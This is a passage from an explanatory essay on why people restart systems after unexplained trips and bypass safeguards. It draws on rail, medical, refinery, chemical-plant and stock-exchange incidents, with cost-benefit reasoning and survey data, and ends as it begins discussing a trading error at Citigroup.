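Better displays appear to help drivers identify why the brakes were applied. In simulator tests for *Development and evaluation of improvements to the TPWS*, a 2007 project by RSSB, Britain's rail safety and standards body, a prototype control unit raised the share of brake applications that drivers diagnosed correctly from 65 to 92 percent. However, a driver who correctly identifies a passed red signal may still fail to call the signaller.

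By 2015, 11 years after the review, the industry's strategy required a panel with three indicator lights on new trains that would use TPWS lines. The Train Protection Strategy Group still planned to assess whether to change the panels on existing trains. The industry had also updated the rules and analysed reset-and-continue events for individual train companies. Those companies were to keep reviewing their driver training. After Purley, RAIB had recommended specific TPWS training for experienced drivers as well as new ones.

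### Why nobody had to find the cause

The radiation machine and the train gave people too little information about the stop. The radiation machine's "Malfunction 54" message could mean opposite errors, and one flashing light on the train covered several situations. Salem's crew had more information, but it was on a panel they distrusted and a printout they had not learned to interpret. A message that identified what had triggered the stop and whether the safeguard had worked would probably have helped in all three cases.

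Resetting was also far easier than investigating. The Therac-25 operator pressed one key on a keyboard, and the train driver reinserted a physical key. Each system stayed stopped until someone reset it, but the reset required no evidence that the danger had passed. Ease of resetting matters less at Salem, because restarting a reactor is a long procedure with many checks. However, none of those checks required anyone to compare the time of the automatic signal with the time the breakers opened, so they did not reveal the fault.

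Neither the clinics nor the reactor crew had to record an explanation for someone else to check before the restart. The train driver's call to the signaller would have served a similar purpose, but the equipment let him move the train without calling. Useful evidence often existed already. Salem had its printout, and the freight locomotive carried a data recorder, which staff downloaded after the train reached its destination. The clinic in Marietta, Georgia, where the first Therac-25 overdose occurred, had no such record because the printout of treatment data was switched off.

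The post-trip review is stronger than just requiring a written cause, because two people have to agree on an explanation and compare it with the plant's records. If only a written cause were required, a tired operator could type "sensor fault". The review should also allow the answer "cause unknown", which would send the decision to someone else. Otherwise, reviewers have an incentive to accept the first plausible explanation, as AECL did with the switch at Hamilton.

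### What accident cases cannot show

Investigators study restarts that went wrong, so these cases cannot show how often an unexamined reset is harmless. At a clinic with 40 pauses on some days, operators must have pressed P many times without hurting anyone. Across all 11 machines, the six known overdoses probably followed a tiny fraction of the treatments that paused. Resetting quickly after an unexplained code looks reckless after an accident, but operators also did it on ordinary days.

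The number of harmful restarts is also uncertain. Hospital staff recognised the overdoses at Marietta and at Yakima, Washington, only much later. Leveson and Turner cite congressional auditors who found that the US medical regulator heard of fewer than 1 percent of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The first breaker failure at Salem was discovered only because a second one followed.

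To estimate the risk, researchers would need a sample of all resets, including those after which nothing happened. Railways could probably collect one, since trains' data recorders log TPWS brake applications and later movements. Researchers could match those logs with signallers' records of calls to see how often drivers moved off without permission. They would still have to find out why each train had stopped, because a driver who skips the call may be just as likely to avoid an accident after a real red signal as after an equipment fault.

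## Pressure to keep running, and the disabling of safeguards

People who restart a system without finding out why it shut down are often in a hurry, because a stopped plant loses money every hour. The hurry may be justified, depending on how much the delay costs and what harm waiting could prevent. The same pressure leads people to disable safeguards in advance, so that the plant never stops and nobody has to decide whether to restart it.

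### When an investigation is worth the delay

Let p be the probability that a real fault caused the trip, H the average harm from restarting with that fault in place, and D the cost of the delay while the crew investigates. If an investigation would avert the harm, it is worth the delay when:

p × H > D

If H is £10 million and D is £200,000, the break-even probability is D divided by H, or 2 percent. In the earlier furnace example, a real fault caused one trip in six. Investigating each trip would cost £200,000 and avert an average of about £1.7 million in harm.

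H is smaller than the cost of the worst accident, because many faulty restarts do no damage. If one in ten caused a £100 million explosion and the others did no damage, H would be £10 million. Investigations also miss faults, and one that found only half of them would raise the break-even probability to 4 percent.

A quick check can be worthwhile even when a full investigation is not. Suppose an hour's check costs £20,000 and finds 60 percent of faults. It pays for itself if the probability of a real fault is above about 0.3 percent. If the crew checks the furnace and finds nothing, that probability falls from 17 to about 7 percent, which is still high enough to justify the full investigation. If it had started at 2 percent, a clean check would lower it to 0.8 percent, and the crew could reasonably restart.

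### Who pays for the delay and who pays for the accident

The person who decides whether to restart rarely bears both costs in full. The table uses invented shares to show how the break-even probability changes with how much of each cost this person bears.

| Who decides | Delay cost they feel | Harm they feel | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company as a whole | £200,000 | £10 million | 2% |
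| A supervisor blamed for all of the delay but only a tenth of the harm | £200,000 | £1 million | 20% |
| An operator who will stand beside the furnace and gets little blame for the delay | £20,000 | £10 million | 0.2% |

This supervisor would restart the furnace without investigating, because the 17 percent chance of a real fault is below the 20 percent threshold. On average, that decision costs the company about £1.5 million. The supervisor may have estimated the danger accurately and still have good personal reasons to restart.

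The lost output is also much easier to see than the harm avoided. At the company's break-even point, 98 of every 100 trips are not caused by a real fault, so nearly every investigation looks like a waste of £200,000, and when one does find a fault, nobody sees the accident it prevented.

A company can change this by not blaming people for stops they made in good faith, so that they have less to lose from a delay. Punishing people after accidents gives them more to lose from an accident, but it also gives them a reason to hide what they did.

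### How often people defeat safeguards

The best figures on disabled safeguards come from German accident insurers and cover industrial machines, such as presses and lathes, more than chemical plants. The insurers call it "defeating" a safeguard when someone, for example, bridges a switch or removes a guard.

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes two surveys. In one, 940 safety experts, mostly inspectors and safety engineers, filled in a short questionnaire at training centres. On average, they estimated that workers in metalworking companies had permanently defeated 14 percent of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23 percent, which add up to the often-quoted figure of 37 percent. In the other, inspectors examined 202 defeated safeguards in detail and asked the machines' operators about them.

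The 37 percent is an average of expert opinions, since nobody counted the devices. A press release on the website of DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, applies the figure to machines, although it originally referred to protective devices. The two shares can differ because most machines have several devices. If ten machines had three guards each and workers had defeated one guard on four of the machines, the share would be 40 percent of machines but only 13 percent of guards.

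In the detailed survey, workers defeated safeguards for practical reasons, most often while setting up a machine or clearing a fault, when they needed to see the moving parts. Some machines could not perform certain tasks with the safeguard active. Defeating safeguards also let people work faster, and often nobody objected. Operators rated the added danger lower than the inspectors did.

A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected 839 responses between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines, permanently on 10 percent and temporarily on 17.2 percent. The estimate was 39.6 percent in wood and metalworking companies and 22.4 percent in the chemical industry. Fault clearance was again the most common occasion for defeating safeguards, named by 63 percent of respondents.

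The two surveys' figures of 37 and 27 percent can't be compared directly, because the older survey asked about devices in metalworking, while the newer one asked about machines across all industries and recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media. However, 57 percent of the newer survey's respondents believed that safeguards were defeated on fewer machines than ten years before, and only 19 percent believed that they were defeated on more.

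Managers often know that safeguards have been defeated. Half of the respondents reported a case in which a superior knew, and only 17 percent could rule it out. Where superiors tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33 percent of machines were affected, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. In those workplaces, 37 percent of respondents reported an accident caused by a defeated safeguard, compared with 18 percent elsewhere.

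Tolerance probably encourages the practice, but these figures may exaggerate its effect. An accident investigation can reveal that a manager knew, so companies that had accidents may be more likely to be counted as tolerant. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item on the same survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to defeated safeguards.

### The timer and the switch at Rotterdam

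Engineers at Esso's refinery in Rotterdam tried to make a bypass safer several years before it contributed to a large fire. A furnace there had a trip that cut off the burner gas if too little liquid was flowing through its tubes. Operators needed to bypass the trip during start-up, so the company added a timer that ended the bypass after five minutes. But it left the old bypass switches, which had no time limit, in place beside the equipment.

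According to AIChE's *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025), the operators thought five minutes was too short. They kept using the old switches without following the company's procedure for managing bypasses.

*Xylene Column Reboiler Tube Rupture and Major Fire* (Marsh, 2022) reconstructs a furnace trip on 21 August 2017. At about 19:30, a short circuit caused a voltage dip that stopped a compressor in the unit and a fan on the boiler that recovered heat from the unit's six furnaces. Dampers opened to send the hot gas up the stack. An operator could find no obvious reason for this and eventually managed to reset the dampers. The gas pressure then rose too high, and all six furnaces tripped.

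The control-room operator and the shift leader decided to restart the furnaces while they were still hot. During the restart, the pump that fed one furnace overloaded and tripped. The control-room operator did not know that the spare pump was out for maintenance. The low-flow trip prevented a restart of that furnace, so the crew bypassed the trip at the local panel at 20:29 and relit the burners.

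A tube overheated and split because there was no liquid to carry the heat away. The fire broke out at 21:22 and burned most of the roughly 110 tonnes of liquid that escaped. Nobody was hurt, but the company had to rebuild all six furnaces, and the unit was out of service for about a year.

The timer would have ended the bypass at about 20:34. With the flow still too low, the trip would then have shut off the gas more than 45 minutes before the fire and probably prevented it.

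The crew had some reason to doubt the low-flow signal. Human Factors Engineering's *Why is the recent ESSO fire investigation important for ergonomics?* (2019), a commentary by two control-room specialists, cites the company's finding that the operators assumed the flow meters were faulty. The control room was also receiving about 250 alarms every ten minutes, more than 60 of them at the highest priority. The alarms included a lower-priority warning about the pump.

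In their commentary, the specialists also point out that a shutdown is expensive and that operators are usually proud of keeping a plant running. Following the company's procedures would have shut down the whole unit, and the crew restarted the furnaces to prevent that. The specialists relied on public reports and did not interview the crew, so these motives are plausible but unconfirmed.

The comparison is especially lopsided here because both sides can be measured in lost time. A three-day full shutdown and investigation would have been worthwhile if the chance of losing the unit for a year was above 0.8 percent, even without counting the cost of six new furnaces.

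Dutch prosecutors later faulted Esso for the restart. Openbaar Ministerie's *Feitenrelaas bij persbericht* (2023), a statement of facts from the public prosecution service, says that Esso should have fixed the cause of the pump failure and started the pump before the furnace. It also says that Esso should not have used unauthorised bypasses, and that its environmental permit required operators to follow the start-up instructions.

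After the fire, the refinery's technical staff studied the timers and concluded that five minutes was enough. They also changed every bypass switch without a timer to require a supervisor's key. AIChE does not explain how the staff tested the limit. Five minutes may be enough for a planned start but feel too short to a crew restarting six furnaces at once. If the company had tested the limit with its operators when it installed the timers, it could have either convinced them that the limit was long enough or corrected the setting, and then removed the old switches.

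### Disabling several safeguards for the same reason

AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* (2019) describes an alumina plant that had a stronger reason to avoid stopping. Steam pressure pushed a hot slurry through the plant's vessels, and the slurry tended to solidify if it stopped moving. Staff habitually disabled safeguards to keep production going.

In 1999, an electrical failure cut power to the process while the steam pressure stayed on. The automatic pressure control was in manual mode and the high-pressure trip was bypassed so that operators could apply extra pressure to move the slurry. Staff had also disabled pressure relief valves because they leaked after opening. A vessel burst, injuring 29 people and causing tens of millions of dollars in damage.

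Plants use several safeguards so that if one fails, another can still work. If three safeguards each failed independently once in 100 demands, all three would fail together once in a million demands. That calculation doesn't apply when the same production problem gives people a reason to disable all three.

### The restart at Bayer CropScience

The best-documented case is an explosion on 28 August 2008 at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. This account comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011). The plant was restarting after a long planned shutdown, not a trip, and had replaced its control system during that shutdown. The case still shows how a harmless bypass can become dangerous.

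Operators used the vessel that exploded, called the residue treater, to destroy leftover methomyl, an insecticide, by heating it in solvent. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down. Operators were supposed to fill the vessel about 30 percent full with clean solvent, circulate it and heat it to 135°C before adding any waste. The hot solvent diluted the methomyl and broke it down as fast as it arrived. Interlocks kept the feed valve closed if the vessel was too cold or the solvent was not circulating.

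The heater was too weak for this job. More than one operator told investigators that it could reach only about 130°C. Some operators therefore bypassed the temperature interlock and opened the feed valve when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees too cold. The reaction supplied the remaining heat, and nothing went wrong.

In August 2008, operators bypassed the interlock again without first filling the vessel with solvent or heating it. Programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed. At about 4 a.m., an operator began feeding waste into the nearly empty vessel. Because of faults elsewhere in the unit, the waste contained up to 40 percent methomyl, nearly twice the normal amount. By evening, the liquid was at 60 to 65°C, at least 70 degrees too cold.

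After an operator started the circulation pump, the temperature began to climb. He thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed and the methomyl was producing the heat. A high-pressure alarm sounded at about 22:25, and he sent two colleagues to look for a blocked vent. The vessel exploded at 22:33 and killed both. Authorities advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

The two men who died had gone to the vessel from elsewhere in the unit, while the operator who controlled the feed was in the control room. The person who decides to bypass a safeguard may therefore be in less physical danger than their colleagues.

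The Safety+Health magazine summary *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast* attributes the early restart to pressure to resume production. The CSB report itself is more cautious. Staff acknowledged that management had set no specific deadline, but stocks of methomyl were dwindling and demand for the pesticide made from it had risen. Many staff were working 60 to 70 hours a week and looked forward to returning to routine. People can evidently feel pressure to restart without being ordered to hurry.

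The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considered the two bypassed interlocks the most important protection against too much methomyl in the vessel. It also found many other failures, including a missing valve, inadequate training and laboratory results that nobody reviewed. Its report contains conflicting accounts of the access controls. One passage describes a password that control-room operators did not have, while another attributes the bypass to a lack of password control.

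Bayer had missed a chance to find the problem in 2005, when a team analysed the unit's hazards. The team assumed that the interlocks would always be active and apparently did not know about the weak heater, so it never recommended replacing it. A new heater would have removed the operators' reason for the bypass. After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2017) wanted Bayer's hazard analyses to examine the risk of people intentionally bypassing safeguards.

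### How harmless bypasses make the next one seem safe

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *normalisation of deviance* to describe how a group gradually comes to accept a departure from its own safety standards. She developed it in a 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up shortly after launch in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after previous flights, and each safe return made it easier to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

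When someone bypasses a safeguard for a good reason and no accident follows, the next person may take this as evidence that the bypass is safe. After enough repetitions, the bypass can become the normal way to do the job, and the written limit starts to look overcautious.

A bypass that causes no accident is evidence that bypassing is safe, but much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a bypass causes an accident one time in 50, the 2 percent break-even probability from the earlier example. An operator who used it 20 times would still have a 67 percent chance of never seeing an accident. The operator would need about 150 uses without an accident to be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 2 percent, and few crews start up a furnace or reactor that often.

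Even 150 harmless uses of a bypass would be informative only if the conditions stayed the same. At Bayer, the earlier bypasses showed that operators could safely add waste to a vessel of solvent that was a few degrees too cold. They provided almost no evidence about adding unusually concentrated waste to a nearly empty, unheated vessel. The bypass was the same in both cases, so it could easily feel just as familiar.

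Normalisation differs from reasonably discounting false alarms. Operators who discount an unreliable alarm have evidence about its reliability, because each check shows whether the danger was real. But when they bypass a safeguard and no accident follows, they may learn nothing about how close the process came to one.

People also learn to defeat safeguards from one another. In the newer German survey, 21 percent of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat safeguards at their company, and in several cases the fitters had explained how to do it. New workers who learn a bypass this way may not realise they are breaking a rule, so warning individuals to be more careful is unlikely to help much.

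Normalisation is an easy explanation after an accident, because every earlier bypass then looks like a step towards it. At Bayer, the bypass began because the heater was weak, and normalisation helps explain why operators trusted the bypass in much worse conditions. A new heater would have been a more reliable remedy than trying to prevent normalisation.

### When operators have good reasons

People who bypass safeguards are often dealing with a real problem. The German inspectors found machines that could not do their work with the safeguard on, and Bayer's operators had a heater that could not reach the required temperature. Spurious trips also cost money, and each one leads to another risky start-up.

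The furnace example shows how strong this pressure can become. The furnace averages 0.5 spurious trips a year, which cost £100,000 a year at £200,000 each. It also averages 0.1 real demands a year. If each would cause a £10 million accident without the trip, permanently bypassing the trip would cost an average of £1 million a year, so it is clearly worth keeping.

More than five spurious trips a year would cost more than the accidents the protection prevents. On money alone, bypassing the protection would then look like the better choice, even though it could kill someone. The sensible response is to repair the sensor or add a second one to confirm its reading, which would almost certainly cost less than £1 million a year.

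The cost of a spurious trip can include the risk of an accident during the restart. If one start in 1,000 caused a £10 million accident, this risk would add £10,000 to the cost of each trip, an increase of about 5%. If one start in 50 did, it would add £200,000 and double the cost. Reliable figures for the danger of a restart are scarce, so an operator who considers a stop more dangerous than a bypass may be right. But the plant should settle that question in advance, with engineers who have time to study it.

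AIChE advises that a real process demand should typically activate a safeguard less than once a year. If it trips more often, the process design may be faulty. A plant that treats frequent trips as a reason for repairs gives its operators an alternative to bypassing the safeguard.

### Permits, time limits and registers

Because some bypasses are necessary for tests, repairs and start-ups, companies try to control them through *bypass management*. Chevron's *Bypassing Critical Protections* (2018), a company standard, is a fairly typical example. It requires staff to consider alternatives first and to bypass as few safeguards as possible. It also includes these rules:

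- A permit or equivalent document states how long the bypass may last and carries the signatures of those who authorised it.
- After 72 hours, the bypass needs the more thorough review that the company uses for changes to a plant.
- Staff tag the bypassed safeguard and record it in a register in the control room, and they tell the next shift about it.
- If no equivalent device can take over, a qualified person must continuously watch the process and be able to provide the same protection by hand.
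- Nobody may bypass a safeguard during abnormal conditions to maintain production.

A time limit greatly reduces the chance that a real danger arises during the bypass. With 0.1 real demands a year, the chance of one in 72 hours is about 1 in 1,200, compared with roughly 1 in 10 over a year. If someone watches the process during the bypass and fails one time in ten, as designers often assume, the chance of an unprotected demand in those 72 hours falls to about 1 in 12,000.

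These figures assume that dangers are equally likely at all times. Dangers are much more likely during a difficult restart, so even a one-hour bypass can be too long, as at Rotterdam. During a restart, the ban on bypassing safeguards for production reasons is therefore probably more important than the 72-hour limit. The standard gives no reason for choosing 72 hours.

Chevron exempts start-up bypasses that end automatically after a set time. This is sensible because it makes the safer kind of bypass less work than one without a timer. Operators at Rotterdam had the opposite incentive, because the switch without a timer gave them as long as they wanted and they could use it without the paperwork.

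Permits also give the people who sign them more reason to consider the harm, because they can expect questions after an accident. But if the same manager is responsible for production targets, the signature may add little protection. A supervisor's key has the same weakness. At Rotterdam, the shift leader had joined the decision to restart the furnaces, so giving him a key might not have prevented the bypass.

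A register is useful only if people report their bypasses, and they are unlikely to request a permit for a makeshift one. The Energy Institute's safety leaflet *Bypassing safety controls* describes maintenance workers who found a nail jammed into the silence button of an alarm for hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas.

There is little direct evidence that bypass management prevents accidents. Operators at the Rotterdam company routinely ignored its bypass procedure. The German survey links tolerant managers to more defeated safeguards and more accidents, which suggests that enforcement matters, but it did not compare companies with and without permits or registers. Asked which measures would help most, 72 percent of respondents chose safeguards that can, for example, detect tampering or distinguish people from machinery, and 67 percent chose a clear commitment by management. These figures reflect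 the opinions of experienced people rather than measured results.

Plants could collect better evidence themselves. Many control systems can record when a bypass begins and ends, and staff could compare those records with the permits before and after a change such as the supervisor keys at Rotterdam. They could count the bypasses without a permit to see how often people ignored the procedure. A long series of permits for the same safeguard would suggest that equipment needs repair, as Bayer's heater did.

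## Trading halts and the overriding of order blocks

The manager who authorises a bypass or restart at a plant is often also responsible for the plant's output. Stock exchanges avoid this conflict of interest when they halt a falling market, because trading restarts by rule and nobody has to approve it. Banks and brokers also block or suspend their own orders, but a trader or support desk usually decides what happens next.

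### A restart that nobody approves

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6 percent. A year later, US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading in all shares. The current rules use the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

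The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from large trading and investment firms, describes the sequence:

1. A central data system receives the value of the index every second and sends out a message when the index crosses a limit.
2. Each exchange halts the shares listed on it, and the other exchanges follow.
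3. For 15 minutes, traders can enter and cancel orders on most exchanges, but the exchanges do not match buyers with sellers.
4. Each listing exchange reopens its shares through an auction. The other exchanges generally wait for that auction before they resume trading in a share.

The auction gathers the waiting orders and trades them at one price. In an analysis for the stock exchange IEX, Connault (2020) examined orders for a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index just before a halt ended on 9 March 2020. The highest bid was $205 and the lowest offer was $187. In normal trading these orders would have matched at once, but during the halt they accumulated until a price of about $193 could match roughly 25,000 shares on each side.

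No one has to explain why the market fell or declare it safe to reopen, but people do help carry out the halt. In March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened a conference call as the index neared the limit, and staff at CME, the main exchange for share-index futures, stopped trading by hand about a minute after each halt was triggered. Futures are contracts to buy or sell at a later date, and their prices often move before share prices do. Since October 2020, CME has reopened futures trading five minutes before share trading resumes, to provide a recent price for the reopening auctions.

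All the judgement goes into setting the limits, which the exchanges have changed repeatedly. The limits were first reached on 27 October 1997, when they were still set in index points. A fall of 350 points, only 4.54 percent, stopped trading for half an hour. Prices kept falling after trading resumed, and a second halt closed the market for the day. Staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, found that the index had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges raised the limits to 10, 20 and 30 percent. On 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9 percent in minutes without reaching the 10 percent limit, and the exchanges then lowered the limits to their present levels.

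### Pauses in a single market

The May 2010 crash did trigger one safeguard. At 2:45:28 p.m., CME's system automatically paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, buyers then returned and prices began to recover, even though the selling program that regulators blamed for the crash kept running until 2:51.

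Prices began to recover while that program was still selling, so the more urgent problem was probably a shortage of buyers. A pause lets traders reassess their strategies and lets algorithms reset their parameters, according to the regulators' report quoted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010). An advisory committee agreed that the five-second pause had worked well but thought it might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Nobody can know whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

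Pausing the futures did not protect individual shares, some of which traded for as little as one cent that afternoon. In June 2010, the SEC approved halts for single stocks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the first version, which paused trading for five minutes after a price moved 10 percent within five minutes. In 2012, the SEC approved a replacement called *limit up–limit down*, which its *Investor Bulletin* presents as a way to prevent trades after large, sudden price moves. The replacement sets a band around each share's price and can pause trading when a sharp rise or fall takes the price to the edge of the band.

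### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide breakers tripped four times in ten days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, each time at the 7 percent limit. The table uses the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's figures, with falls measured from the previous close.

| Date | Time of trip | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
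| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt. This alone does not mean the halts failed, because they are meant to keep trading orderly while prices adjust. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with early halts, about as many shares traded in the opening and reopening auctions combined as in a normal opening auction in January.

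Prices also became steadier after the auctions, but the group's report is inconsistent about how much. In the main analysis, volatility mostly settled near the level of other days in that turbulent spring, but according to the conclusion it returned to about its level in January, before the turmoil, which would be a much better result.

Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, also found an improvement when they compared trading before and after the halts in shares near the bottom of the S&P 500 and just outside it. The federation's press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, reports that returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. But the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after these halts than after single-stock halts.

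Both these favourable accounts come from the organisations that run the halts. A before-and-after comparison also tends to make a halt look more effective than it was, because a market that has just dropped 7 percent is near its most disorderly and might have calmed down anyway.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which compares the change after an event with the change in a group the event did not affect, to remove changes that would have happened anyway. By this measure, the halts made prices more volatile immediately after trading resumed and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. They also increased trading, particularly purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market despite the initial disruption.

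These results can be consistent if the first minutes after a halt are difficult and the calm comes later. The evidence for the difficult start seems more reliable than the evidence that the halts caused the calm. A market-wide halt stops normal trading in all American shares, so any comparison group has to come from another day or another market.

It is also unclear whether 15 minutes is the right length for a halt. Connault notes that computers can run an auction in less time. At times during the 9 March halt, many orders disappeared together for no visible reason, possibly because people were cancelling them manually. If so, the time was useful to them, but Connault leaves that judgement to traders.

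The 9 March halt also came late because the index uses a share's previous closing price until the share first trades that day. Many shares on the NYSE had not yet opened, so the index understated the fall. Connault estimates that up-to-date prices would have tripped the breaker at 9:30:01, more than four minutes earlier. After the halt, 28 shares in the index had still not traded that day. A market that reopens on a timer can therefore do so while the index used to trigger halts still includes old prices.

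### When trading reopened badly

The single-stock halts worked much less well on 24 August 2015, when prices fell steeply at the opening and exchanges halted individual securities 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these halts involved 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds that trade like shares), an average of more than three halts each.

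A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning, nearly half of the shares the funds held did not start trading on the NYSE at the opening, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth. Many securities were then hard to reopen after their halts (Bauguess, 2020, *Financial Markets Functioning Well in a Pandemic*).

One cause was the *collar* that NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the funds, put on its reopening auctions. To prevent extreme prices, the collar limited how far the new price could be from a reference price. Suppose a fund worth $50 has dropped to $30 and the collar allows a move of 10 percent. The auction can reopen the fund at no more than $33, even if buyers would pay $45. Their orders go partly unfilled, the price jumps as soon as normal trading resumes, and the jump triggers another halt.

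The SEC's findings fit this pattern. According to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, the Arca auctions left many orders unfilled and slowed the funds' recovery.

ICI, the American fund industry's association, argued that the halts had worked and blamed the exchanges' uncoordinated reopening rules. It had an interest in clearing the funds of blame, but the unfilled orders support its argument. Eric Noll, who ran the broker Convergex, gave an SEC committee another reason. According to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, he said that the professional firms that usually buy and sell often stayed out of the reopening auctions, which kept the cycle going. The auctions ran on a timer, so they took place even when too few buyers had turned up.

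The exchanges responded by adding a condition to the timer. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* describes how the halt is automatically extended when buy and sell orders are badly out of balance. Like an industrial permissive, this condition delays the restart until a measurement is acceptable, but no person has to approve the restart.

During the March 2020 halts, two exchanges had such extensions and Nasdaq did not. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that funds without the extension were more likely to halt again within 5 or 30 minutes of reopening. The extension may not explain the whole difference, because the exchanges list different funds. Nasdaq has since adopted it too.

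### How an approaching halt can speed up selling

Traders know the limits that trigger a halt and can watch the index approach them. If they fear being unable to sell during a halt, they may sell beforehand and so help to cause it. Traders call this the *magnet effect*.

Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, describes a mathematical model by Chen, a finance professor at MIT, with Petukhov, Wang and Xing, that compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so shares become riskier to hold as the price nears the limit that triggers one. Some investors sell to avoid that risk. The price then has to drop further to attract buyers, which brings the limit closer still. In the model, volatility rises sharply near the limit, and the chance of a halt grows faster and faster.

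The researchers looked for the same pattern in S&P 500 futures trades between 2013 and 2020. As the market got closer to a limit, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, further falls became more likely, and trading increased. These results match the model, but large falls probably increase volatility and trading even without a circuit breaker, so the futures data cannot fully separate the two explanations.

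China's experience is the best-known evidence for the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker with a first limit of 5 percent. It tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly withdrew it. Later that year, a committee advising the SEC cited some evidence that selling had intensified as Chinese prices approached a 7 percent limit, because traders wanted to finish selling before the market closed. But Chinese shares are more volatile than American ones, so a 5 percent limit would have tripped fairly often even without a magnet effect.

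The American halts of 1997 are weaker evidence of the same problem. The second limit was close to the first, and reaching it late in the day would close the market until morning. Many in the industry believed that the prospect of an early close increased selling after the first halt.

The exchanges' working group saw no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent in the March 2020 data. The index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March and 12.18 percent on 16 March, each time turning back before it reached the next limit. The exchanges' federation also reports that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

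This evidence is weaker than it appears, because traders usually had almost no time to react to an approaching limit. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, and the one on 16 March came after a single second. Only the 18 March halt followed a gradual decline, which lasted about two hours. The working group draws no conclusion about the 20 percent limit, which should frighten sellers most because it would close the market for the day.

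The magnet effect is probably real in some conditions, and is most likely where the limit is tight and the closure long. Chen recommends setting limits according to a market's normal volatility, and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on price alone. Chen saw no obvious signs of this before the March 2020 halts and thinks the market would probably have been fine without them. If so, the halts were close to spurious trips, because the fall in prices was real but the market was still working.

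### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Market-wide halts deal with the combined behaviour of thousands of traders, but a single firm's faulty software needs a different kind of stop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened in 2012 when the American broker Knight Capital did not have one.

While Knight was preparing its order-routing system for a new trading program on 1 August, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the system's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. The function split customers' orders into smaller ones, but a change in 2005 had moved the part that counted completed trades, so it could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough. Nobody had tested the function after that change.

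From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", which named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. In the 45 minutes after trading opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Senior staff could see an unusually large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that would stop new orders. The firm's main risk monitor also depended on someone watching it, and that person had to know the limits because the screen did not show them.

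Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old function then started on those servers too, which made the problem worse. It was reasonable to suspect the newest code, but if they had disconnected the router first, they could have tested that guess without sending more faulty orders.

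Knight lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures to guide staff during such an incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Plant operators usually diagnose a fault after the trip, but Knight's staff had to diagnose the fault, and decide whether it justified a stop, while it was still doing damage.

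The previous October, one of Knight's desks had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that fault but did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's London trading business had many more safeguards than Knight. On 2 May 2022, a trader there meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

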